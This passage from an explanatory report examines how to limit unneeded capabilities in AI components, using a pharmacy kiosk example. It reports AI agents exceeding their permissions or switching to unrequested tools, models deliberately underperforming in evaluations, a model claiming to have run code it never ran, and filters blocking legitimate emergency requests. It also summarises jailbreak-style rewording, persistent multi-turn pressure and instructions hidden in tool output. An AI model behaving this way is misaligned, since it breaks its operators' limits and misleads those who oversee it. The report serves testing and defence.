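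Only some of the bad answers came from latent capabilities. In the Common Sense Media tests, a researcher using an account for a six-year-old asked a toy called Bondu about "four twenty", and it explained where this slang term for cannabis came from. A toy for six-year-olds doesn't need that knowledge. Another toy, Miko 3, was tested with an account for an eight-year-old. When a researcher mentioned jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, it suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window. A toy does need to be able to talk about jumping, but Miko 3 did it badly. Removing unneeded capabilities would help with the first kind of answer but not the second, and the 27 percent includes both.

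### Customer-service bots that did other work

The same thing happens with customer-service bots, where the stakes are lower. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, discovered that its sales assistant ran on ChatGPT. One asked it to write a program to solve fluid-flow equations, and it did. Another got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar.

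A month later, a customer of the delivery firm DPD tried to find a missing parcel through its chatbot and got no useful help. He asked it for a poem criticising the company, then persuaded it to swear at him. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. If that is correct, the incident had two triggers, an update that weakened a restriction and an annoyed customer who then found the gap.

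These users knew they were asking for something outside the bot's job, but they were curious or bored, not serious attackers. The operator pays its supplier for the unrelated work, and a rude poem can embarrass the firm. Neither bot could do much more than write text. The dealership's bot had no tool for completing a sale, so the dealership could refuse to honour the one-dollar offer.

### Actions that nobody requested

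A model can also use a capability it doesn't need without a user or an attacker prompting it. When Yang and colleagues made ordinary tools fail in simulations, some models switched to more powerful tools that nobody had asked them to use. Simulations can't show how often this would happen in daily use, but it could happen in any product whose model has tools it doesn't need.

If the calendar failed to respond, the kiosk's model might search the pharmacy's mailbox for the customer's collection date. The customer would get an answer, but the search would expose other people's medical details to the model, even though no one meant any harm. If the connector could not read the mailbox, the kiosk would at worst show an apology instead of the date.

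### How often it happens

Case reports can show that accidents from unused functions are possible and how they happen, but not how likely one is in the next product. Investigators study a routine like Power Peg after it has lost a firm a large sum of money. They have no reason to visit the thousands of firms where similar code never runs, so nobody counts those cases.

The toy tests have a different bias because testers chose many of their questions expecting trouble. Tangermann writes that NBC's plush cat "eagerly" described atrocities during play sessions, but in the NBC report itself, *An AI toy for 3-year-olds described gang rape*, Collier and Perlo (2026) explain that the reporters had asked about historical atrocities. Few three-year-olds would ask about those, but many ask how babies are made, so the BBC's question was closer to ordinary use. The BBC reported no worrying remarks in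 a trial with a family, though one family is too few to show how common such remarks are.

Similarly, Common Sense Media's testers judged 27 percent of outputs inappropriate, but only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had ever said something inappropriate. The charity concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report, and it is probably right, since another 33 percent of those parents were unsure and many conversations happen out of their hearing.

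But one figure is a share of outputs and the other is a share of families. Suppose 27 percent of a toy's replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, and each reply was independent of the others. The chance of ten replies without a bad one would be 0.73¹⁰, or about 4 percent. Nearly every child would hear an inappropriate reply within the first ten, and it is hard to believe that so few parents would notice. The rate in ordinary play is therefore probably well below 27 percent, but nobody has measured it.

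A low rate can still be too high for a product with many users. If one kiosk conversation in 10,000 ended in dangerous advice, a pharmacist might never see it happen, but a chain with 500 kiosks, each serving 100 customers a day, would have five such conversations daily. The integrator also has to weigh how serious each kind of failure is, since a double dose could kill a customer while an unwanted poem wastes only a few seconds.

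The cases that best support the avionics view are those in which something around an unused function changed, such as a rocket's flight path or the meaning of a flag. An integrator who can't study every unused function continuously could at least review them whenever the product, its surroundings or a component changes. That would not be enough for a language model, because a customer can reach one of the kiosk model's unused skills by typing a sentence, whereas Power Peg could run again only after a flag was reused and a server was missed.

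## Can an integrator find out what a component is able to do?

An integrator can review unused functions after a change only if they know which functions exist. In the avionics view, the integrator must obtain a list of them. In the containment view, nobody can produce a reliable list, so the integrator should design the product without one. The answer differs between the kiosk's motor board and its language model, mainly because people can read the board's design but not the model's.

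### Searching a design for hidden paths

Electrical engineers have long used sneak circuit analysis to find functions that nobody meant to build. A sneak circuit is an unexpected path through a system that can start an unwanted function, or block a wanted one, even when every part works correctly. According to *Sneak Path Analysis* (Gregory, 2017), the method grew out of work at Boeing in the 1960s. Two Boeing engineers then wrote a manual for NASA, the *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (Rankin and White, 1970).

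Suppose one switch in the kiosk releases locker 12 and another releases the service panel behind all the lockers. An engineer wants a single warning lamp to light when either the locker or the panel is open, so they connect both lines to it. This joins the two lines, and releasing the locker now also releases the panel. Someone who tested the switches, the lamp and the locks individually would find nothing wrong with them.

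To find the problem, an analyst breaks the design into its simplest elements, traces the paths through them and looks for patterns that have caused trouble before. ECSS's *Sneak analysis*, a procedure from the European space standards body, covers unexpected flows of data and logic as well as wiring, so an analyst could apply it to the connector's software.

The analyst needs accurate drawings or code, and a lot of time. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) bases the analysis on engineering and manufacturing documents and recommends it only where the potential for a hazard is high, because it costs so much. Gregory notes that safety engineers have not widely adopted the analysis.

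The kiosk's integrator could probably justify a small analysis of the locks if the board's supplier provided a circuit diagram. The integrator couldn't justify a similarly small analysis of the language model, because nobody can trace its capabilities to particular weights.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

An integrator can test a component without understanding its design, but needs many tests to support a strong claim. Suppose each conversation with the kiosk has the same probability p of producing a dangerous answer, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations are all safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n are safe, the integrator can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5 percent.

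After n trials without a failure, an integrator can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figures for industrial safety functions.

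The last column of the table shows how long a chain of 500 kiosks, each serving 100 customers a day, would take to collect the evidence.

| Claimed rate of dangerous answers | Clean conversations needed, 95% confidence | Time for 500 kiosks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Less than a day |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 60 days |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 164 years |

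In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its developers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

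Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that evidence of careful development raises the odds, but not dramatically.

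These limits are less severe for the kiosk. It doesn't need the reliability of a flight-control computer, and the integrator can run thousands of test conversations at once. If each conversation cost a tenth of a cent, three billion would cost $3 million, which a large supplier could afford.

Somebody would still have to judge three billion answers. If an automated judge missed one dangerous answer in five at random, the integrator would need only a quarter more tests. It would be much worse if the judge always missed the same kind of dangerous answer, because that kind would go undetected however many tests the integrator ran.

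### What a service record leaves out

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ladkin interprets this strictly, requiring the inputs in the record to have the same distribution as the inputs in the new product. One of his examples is the maintenance mode that some critical software enters when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In this mode, the software shows its internal data to a technician and stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually leave out maintenance sessions. If the new product occasionally sends that combination in ordinary use, the software will fail, even though its record shows no failures and nearly all the inputs matched.

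In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The program had no need for location data, and its developers had deliberately avoided using any. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Running the program with a good signal would not have exposed the dependency, however long it ran without trouble.

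The same problem affects functions that customers rarely use. Suppose a supplier reports ten million kiosk conversations without a dangerous answer, but only 40 of those customers asked about taking a double dose. For that question, n is 40 and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5 percent on the failure rate, which is too high for a pharmacy. If nobody had asked, the record would contain no evidence about how the component answers that question.

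A supplier's wider record can cover functions that one integrator doesn't use, because other customers use them, so it is sensible for the FAA to count wide use in a chip's favour. But the record mostly shows that the functions work. The kiosk's integrator is worried that the connector can send email at all, and that worry remains even if the connector has sent billions of emails without losing one.

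Records for whole operating systems are even harder to use. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a firm that offers an assessor about 100 million failure-free hours as proof that an operating system is reliable enough for a safety function. The system keeps information in memory from startup to shutdown, so the whole sequence of inputs in between counts as one trial. Such sequences hardly ever repeat, and they see no practical way for the firm to show that future sequences will match past ones.

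If the kiosk clears the conversation after each customer, every trial starts from the same state. The integrator can then reasonably count each conversation as a trial, as long as the model, its instructions and the mix of customers stay the same.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Ordinary tests can miss some of a language model's abilities, so researchers use elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring them out. To find out which elicitation methods work, they hide a known ability in a model and check whether each method recovers it.

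In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models, now old, to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

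The method worked less well when the examples contained many mistakes or when the model couldn't imitate them closely. An integrator who tests for a skill therefore needs someone who can demonstrate it properly.

A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was more like a real audit. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities during evaluations, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

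Training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it was less useful for identifying which ones had underperformed deliberately. That limitation matters less to an integrator, who needs to know what the model can do rather than whether it was underperforming on purpose.

The example had to come from the right task, though, because training on tasks the models already did honestly did not reliably reveal the hidden ability. An integrator who never thinks to test for a skill could train a component extensively on other subjects and see no sign of that skill.

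Fine-tuning doesn't always reveal more than prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on four versions of a Mistral model. Two were password-locked, and two had abilities suppressed by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing. The table shows the percentage accuracy each method recovered. "Base" and "instruct" are the versions before and after the supplier trained the model to follow instructions.

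| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit breakers, base | Circuit breakers, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Putting five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different words. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the ones whose connections changed most when a model underperformed. Their method did well in all four columns, but two prompting methods beat it on the locked base model. When the researchers merely instructed a different Mistral model to answer badly, fine-tuning reached 68 percent on a general exam, while examples in the prompt reached 16 percent. An integrator should therefore try several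 methods and rely on the highest score.

An integrator may also want to know whether a component has a habit that appears only in certain conditions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to leave out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, as is the case in a pharmacy kiosk. They also built four models with different bad habits and the same trigger, along with five harmless counterparts. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of adversarial prompt.

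Their alternative is to fine-tune the model on open examples of the suspected habit while letting only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. Under this limit, a model that already has the habit picks it up faster than one that doesn't. For most of the habits, the difference was clearest when 3 to 10 percent of these parameters could change.

The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When training could change only 5 percent of its parameters, the model learned to do this openly at 64 percent of the level it reached when training could change all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in this model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a false alarm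 or misses a habit. The method also needs examples of the habit and doesn't identify what triggers it.

The fine-tuning in such a test might teach the model a skill rather than reveal one it already had. One correct example can hardly teach a model to program, but several hundred might teach it something simpler. Kane and colleagues address this by comparing the model with others that lack the habit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two. For the kiosk, the integrator can err on the safe side and assume that if a skill appears after a few examples, some customer's wording might also bring it out.

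### Searching without knowing what to look for

All these experiments began with a named ability or habit. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, instead tried to build a list of a model's abilities. One model, the "scientist", invents a kind of task, writes a program to score it and gives the task to the model under study. The scientist discards tasks too similar to earlier ones, records the results and starts again.

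With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task, at about ten cents each. They ranged from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. People who checked a sample considered 92 percent of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automated scores, though less so on very difficult tasks.

The search was far from finished, since about 20 percent of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, compared with an average of 27 percent over the whole run. Current models can do much more than GPT-4o. Repeated runs produced similar collections, which helps when comparing models but could also mean that the scientist overlooks the same things every time.

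Integrators can get more practical results by testing the finished product. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, did this for general safety, in-car navigation and voice control of a car's functions, including prototypes from BMW. Their system works like selective breeding:

1. The testers list features of a request, such as its subject, politeness, slang and spelling mistakes.
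2. The program picks random combinations, and a language model turns each into a realistic request.
3. The product responds, and the program scores the response.
4. The program combines and alters the requests that came closest to causing a failure, adds some fresh ones and repeats the cycle.

The researchers ran more than a million tests across 18 combinations of product and model. In an open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5, the basic version of the guided search found an average of 209 failures in two hours, compared with 56 for random requests. A version that rewarded variety found fewer failures but more kinds of failure. But in BMW's car-control prototype, guided search clearly beat random testing with only one of the three models.

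The car-control tests include a check that is well suited to finding latent capabilities. After each request, the program compares the state of 18 functions, such as windows, lights and seat heating, with what the user asked for. If a user asks for the headlights and a window also opens, the test fails. The kiosk's integrator could inspect every locker, the calendar, the outgoing mail and the microphone after each test conversation. They wouldn't need to guess which skill might cause a change, because any unrequested change would count as a failure.

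Text is harder to check this way. The researchers used a language model to judge whether responses were appropriate, and its agreement with human judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for car control but only 0.71 for navigation. The search also covers only the features that the testers listed. Because it looks for failures, its failure rate can't be used in the rule of three, so an integrator needs a separate set of ordinary conversations to apply that rule.

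### Testing a model over the internet

Many integrators rent a closed model and can only send it text. They can still put examples in the prompt, run an automated prompt search, and test the whole kiosk as often as their budget allows. If a test brings out dose advice, they know the model can give it, but otherwise they know only that their own prompts failed. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that prompting can nearly match fine-tuning, but the proof assumes unlimited computing power and access to the fine-tuning data, so it gives a firm with a limited testing budget little assurance that prompting will reveal what the model can do.

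If the supplier sells fine-tuning as a service, the integrator can also train a copy on a few correct examples, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. The integrator normally can't choose which parameters change, as Kane and colleagues' method requires, though suppliers could adapt their services to allow it. Adjusting attention heads requires access to the model's internals. The supplier's documentation may provide some of the missing information, but the integrator has few ways to check it.

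Any change of model by the supplier also resets the count of clean conversations to zero.

### Named skills and complete lists

An integrator can confirm that a model has a skill by seeing it succeed once, but can't prove that a skill is absent, however many attempts fail. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a prompt nobody has found might still bring the skill out. The most an integrator can expect is reasonable evidence of absence, which comes from several methods failing together, including fine-tuning on good examples.

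The kiosk's integrator hardly needs such methods to learn that a general model can give medical advice, because asking it one medical question will show that. The methods are more useful after someone has tried to remove the skill. Kane and colleagues note that in earlier research, a few steps of fine-tuning could restore abilities that unlearning had supposedly erased. If a supplier offers a "collections only" model, the integrator should ask how it performs after fine-tuning on a few good answers about doses.

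The avionics engineer's demand for a complete list is reasonable for the connector and the motor board, provided the suppliers share their designs. The engineer who favours containment is right that any list for the model will have gaps, since even a search of 5,000 rounds kept finding new entries, but would be wrong to skip the tests. The integrator can list the few skills that would be dangerous in a pharmacy, test for each one by name, and assume that the model has any skill they haven't tested for.

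## Do the limits hold when requests and inputs push against them?

If the integrator has to assume that the kiosk's model can give dose advice, customers' safety depends on the limits placed on that ability. In most products, the first limit is the instructions given to the model, and researchers have tested these far more than any other kind of limit.

### Instructions and disguised questions

*OffTopicEval* turned each of 20 openly available models into 21 single-purpose agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each agent's system prompt described its role, what it should and shouldn't do, and how to decline. The researchers then put three sets of questions to it:

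- 50 questions within the agent's job, which it should answer.
- 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy and law, which it should refuse.
- The same 3,351 questions after another model had reworded them to look like part of the agent's job.

They repeated all of this in Chinese and Hindi. A checking model judged that about 99 percent of the reworded questions still asked for the same thing.

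The score combines A, the percentage of in-scope questions the agent answers, with R, the average of its two refusal rates:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered 99.62 percent of in-scope questions in English. It refused 69.73 percent of the direct out-of-scope questions and 4.21 percent of the disguised ones, an average of 36.97 percent. Its score, the harmonic mean of the answer rate and the average refusal rate, is 53.9.

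This formula, the harmonic mean, gives zero to an agent that answers everything and to one that refuses everything. Llama's score of 53.9 is lower than the 68.3 it would have received from an ordinary average, but it is still generous for a model that answered nearly 96 percent of the disguised questions.

The researchers also tested some closed models in English. The table compares the best-known of them with three of the open ones.

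| Model | In-scope questions answered | Direct questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

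A product with a high score can still answer an out-of-scope request if the user keeps rewording it. With further rewording, the researchers got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside the agent's job.

Changing the language changed the results in both directions. Qwen-3 refused 29 percent of disguised questions in English, 40 percent in Chinese and 62 percent in Hindi. Higher refusal rates can be an improvement, but they can also mean that a model understands less. Mistral refused 97 percent of disguised questions in Hindi, but it also refused half the legitimate ones. A pharmacy whose customers speak several languages needs to test both disguised and legitimate questions in each language.

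Answering one disguised question made an agent less likely to refuse the next. The researchers tested an agent that answers questions about human resources before and after it had answered one. Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69 to 3 percent, and its rate for direct questions fell from nearly 100 to 53 percent. Mistral still refused almost every direct question, but its rate for disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 percent. Clearing the conversation between customers wouldn't stop a customer who asks several questions in the same conversation.

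Developers can set the Qwen-3 models to reason at length before they answer. Doing so lowered the scores of five of the seven sizes tested and raised the other two. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 71.6 to 34.2, while the 30-billion-parameter version rose from 65.1 to 88.6. The researchers suspect that long reasoning helps a model justify accepting a request, but that doesn't explain the two improvements, so an integrator would have to test both settings.

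Reminders helped more, but they sometimes led models to answer fewer legitimate questions. One reminder, added after the user's question, directs the model back to its system prompt. It raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent and hardly reduced its legitimate answers. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37 to 94 percent, but the share of legitimate questions that model answered fell from 97 to 57 percent. A gentler version has the model first restate the question in its shortest form. With either reminder, GPT-5 refused 10 or 11 percentage points more of the disguised questions, while the share of legitimate questions it answered fell by less than one point. Reminders work with rented models and cost almost nothing to try, as long as the integrator checks how they affect ordinary customers.

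### Newer models

All those models have successors that follow simple rules better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on requests that conflicted with the product's instructions. On average, the models followed a rule limiting them to permitted topics in 97.1 percent of these conflicts.

Rules about tools were less reliable. An instruction not to use one particular tool held 89.5 percent of the time, but an instruction to use no tools held only 53.2 percent of the time. GPT 5.4 followed every tool rule in the test, while Claude Opus 4.6 followed about 82 percent of the rules about which tools it could use. This adds to the case for disconnecting the kiosk's email tool.

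Compliance also depended on how the rule was worded. On a matched set of direct requests, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent when the rule also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, then fell to 85.0 percent when the rule prescribed the exact refusal as well. Some of that fall may come from models that followed the rule but worded the refusal incorrectly, which the test counted as a failure.

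The benchmark also hid instructions in the content that tools returned, as someone might hide one in the title of a calendar entry. Average compliance was 69.6 percent, compared with 84.6 percent when the conflict came from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of the hidden instructions, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 resisted 5 percent of them, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

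Even good models struggle when several rules apply to one request. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots and found that nearly half involved more than one rule. The chatbots got those wrong about three times as often as the rest. In one example, a firm's chatbot is allowed to describe the firm's products but not to give personal medical advice. When a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, the chatbot should answer only part of the question.

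The researchers wrote 900 requests of this kind for 30 invented companies. When they split the requests so that only one rule applied at a time, five models made errors in 2.4 to 4.2 percent of cases. The same models made errors in 16 to 49 percent of cases when the rules applied together. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models in the full test, was wrong 16 percent of the time. These errors include withholding permitted information as well as giving forbidden advice.

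The kiosk will get this kind of request every day, such as "Are my tablets ready, and can I take two tonight?" An integrator who tests collection questions and dose questions only separately will underestimate how often the kiosk makes mistakes.

Persistent requests can also get a model to break its instructions. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 300 sets of company rules. GPT-4o clearly broke a rule in 0.2 percent of single requests, and in 0.1 percent of short conversations that began innocently and ended with a forbidden request. The researchers then had other models plan the conversation and adapt it to each reply, with up to five strategies per rule and seven turns per attempt. Under this pressure GPT-4o broke 25 percent of the rules, and the other five models broke 38 to 84 percent. The automated judge agreed only moderately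 with human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is far too large for judging errors to explain.

A model can also push against a limit on its own when it cannot reach its goal within that limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents that search for security weaknesses in systems they have permission to examine. When the agents could reach the goal only by exceeding that permission, they did so in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. Models with nearly equal skill differed widely in how well they stayed within their permission, so buying a more capable model does not remove the need to test for this.

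### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Researchers check whether unlearning has really removed knowledge by retraining the model briefly and measuring what returns.

Tests of whether unlearning removes knowledge have to distinguish recovering that knowledge from teaching it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that nobody can guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model those remaining facts, so any improvement meant that they were still in the weights. With every unlearning method tested, the model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy of a model that had the same retraining but no unlearning.

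Training on unrelated material can restore what unlearning removed. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training on ordinary web text brought back biology knowledge, usually within 100 steps. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues with RMU, a common unlearning method that disrupts a model's processing of an unwanted subject. In that experiment, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities.

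A kiosk customer can't retrain the model, but the integrator might. Suppose a supplier sells a model with its medical knowledge removed, and the integrator fine-tunes it on a few hundred friendlier greetings. That fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to advise on drug doses without anybody noticing.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model represents each piece of text as a point in a space with thousands of directions, and texts differ from one another mainly along a few of them. Ordinary unlearning moves the points along those few directions, which retraining reverses quickly. The share of the change that retraining reverses in a given direction is roughly

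1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² measures how much texts vary in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of that variance, the same retraining reverses 3 percent.

The researchers therefore designed a method, MCU, that concentrates the change in the low-variance directions. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters training updates similarly. The table shows a Llama model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which was 57.6 percent before removal. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The last column shows its accuracy on a general exam, originally 65.1 percent.

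| Removal method | After removal | After retraining | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. With CIR and MCU added, it left the model's accuracy only a few points above guessing after retraining and did little damage to its general ability. CIR accounted for much of the drop, lowering accuracy after retraining to 37.2 percent without MCU, while MCU had little effect without CIR.

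Other new methods show smaller gains. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much removed text a model could reproduce after ten rounds of retraining. Models scored 0.999 after removal with RMU, 0.820 with NPO, and 0.752 with FRP, the paper's own method. The retraining material included the removed examples, so some of the recovery was re-teaching, and models recovered much less without them. The method in *BLADE* (2026) removes facts thoroughly, but retraining weakened that removal too.

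A supplier's report that retraining recovered nothing may reflect the training method or damage to the model rather than successful removal. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any of the models, even those from which other algorithms recovered a great deal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models seemed to resist retraining only because removal had badly damaged their general abilities. Two models that still worked, treated with RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points. An integrator should ask how the supplier retrained the model and whether it could still perform its intended task.

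### What a topic filter misses and what it blocks

Results for topic filters are scarcer. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a healthcare provider whose chatbot may give out clinic details but may not diagnose or adjust doses. They filtered requests to five larger models with a small one, GPT-4.1 Nano, which read each request alongside the organisation's rules and decided whether to pass it on. The table gives the range of correct outcomes for the whole product.

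| Request | Correct outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | Answer | 98–100% | 93–95% |
| Allowed, but looks forbidden | Answer | 80–97% | 35–38% |
| Plainly forbidden | Refuse | 13–40% | 97% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | Refuse | 3–20% | 54–61% |

The filter did well on plain requests. With the filter, the product still answered or otherwise mishandled 39 to 46 percent of disguised requests, and it failed on more than 60 percent of legitimate requests that looked suspicious. (The text of the paper gives a figure of over 96 percent for the filter's success on disguised requests, but the paper's table contradicts this.) One of the legitimate requests came from someone who wanted the emergency unit's phone number because a colleague had collapsed with chest pain, and blocking that request is worse than most of the violations the filter is meant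 to prevent.

The low figures without the filter partly reflect strict scoring. A reply to a forbidden request had to contain an explicit refusal, so a polite change of subject could count as a failure. But the researchers also found that in about three in five failures by commercial models on disguised requests, the reply began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. Tests that check for words such as "sorry" at the start of a reply, as Yunis and colleagues' did, would count these replies as successful refusals.

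A larger filter might be more accurate than this small, now old one. An ordinary harm filter would help little, because it checks for harmful content rather than violations of a company's rules. When Varshney and colleagues left those rules out of the instructions, the models gave clearly forbidden answers to 10 to 19 percent of requests. A standard content filter would have flagged at most 0.4 percent of the responses.

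### Different limits fail in different ways

An integrator needs a different test for each kind of limit because each fails differently. Instructions fail to varying degrees, and filters fail on material at the edges of a topic. Removing knowledge from a model fails if the knowledge returns. Permissions usually fail because someone set them up wrongly.

| Limit | What typically breaks it | How to find the failure |
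|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Disguise, persistence, several rules at once | Run many conversations and estimate a rate |
| Topic filter | Allowed and forbidden requests that resemble each other | Test closely matched pairs of requests |
| Removal | Later training, and sometimes a different prompt | Retrain a copy briefly and test it again |
| Permissions | The wrong account, a new tool, a setting lost in an update | Attempt each forbidden action, and repeat after every change |

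A permission error is the most serious of these failures while it lasts, because it affects every customer. It is also the easiest to find, since one attempt will show whether the kiosk's account can send email, while a rare failure to follow an instruction may take thousands of test conversations to appear.

Baracaldo, in *From Alignment to Access Control*, draws a related distinction between policies that demand hard guarantees and policies that people can enforce only by inspecting a model or relying on a model's judgement. "Never send email" is in the first group, and the integrator can enforce it with a permission. "Never advise on doses" is in the second as long as the kiosk's model writes its own sentences.

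### Whether stacked limits fail together

Integrators often stack limits in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the kiosk's instructions fail on 2 percent of dose questions and its filter fails on 4 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 of the questions, or 1 in 1,250. If every question that gets past the instructions also gets past the filter, both fail on 2 percent, or 1 in 50. The general rule is

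P(both fail) = P(instructions fail) × P(filter fails, given that the instructions have failed)

and multiplying the two separate rates is valid only if the second term equals the filter's ordinary failure rate.

The *COMPASS* results allow a rough check of whether the filter and the model fail independently, because the same filter screened requests to five models. Without the filter, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3 refused only 3 and 4 percent of disguised requests, so their results with it mostly reflect the filter. Those results imply that the filter missed about 47 percent of disguised requests. Multiplying that figure by the failure rate of each of the other three models gives the share of requests that should have got past both the filter and that model if their failures were independent.

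| Model behind the filter | Model's own failure rate | Both should fail, if independent | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.6% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.3% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 81.4% | 38.6% | 42.5% |

The actual failure rates are 2 to 4 percentage points higher than predicted in all three rows. The filter and the models therefore seem to have failed almost independently, with a slight tendency to miss the same requests. The calculation is only approximate because it uses averages over eight organisations. Both layers are so weak that about two in five disguised requests still have the wrong outcome, even when the layers fail almost independently.

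Nobody had designed those requests to get past both the filter and the model. A determined user will look for wording that does, and the two separate rates are a poor guide to how long that will take. Once found, that wording may work on every kiosk in the chain.

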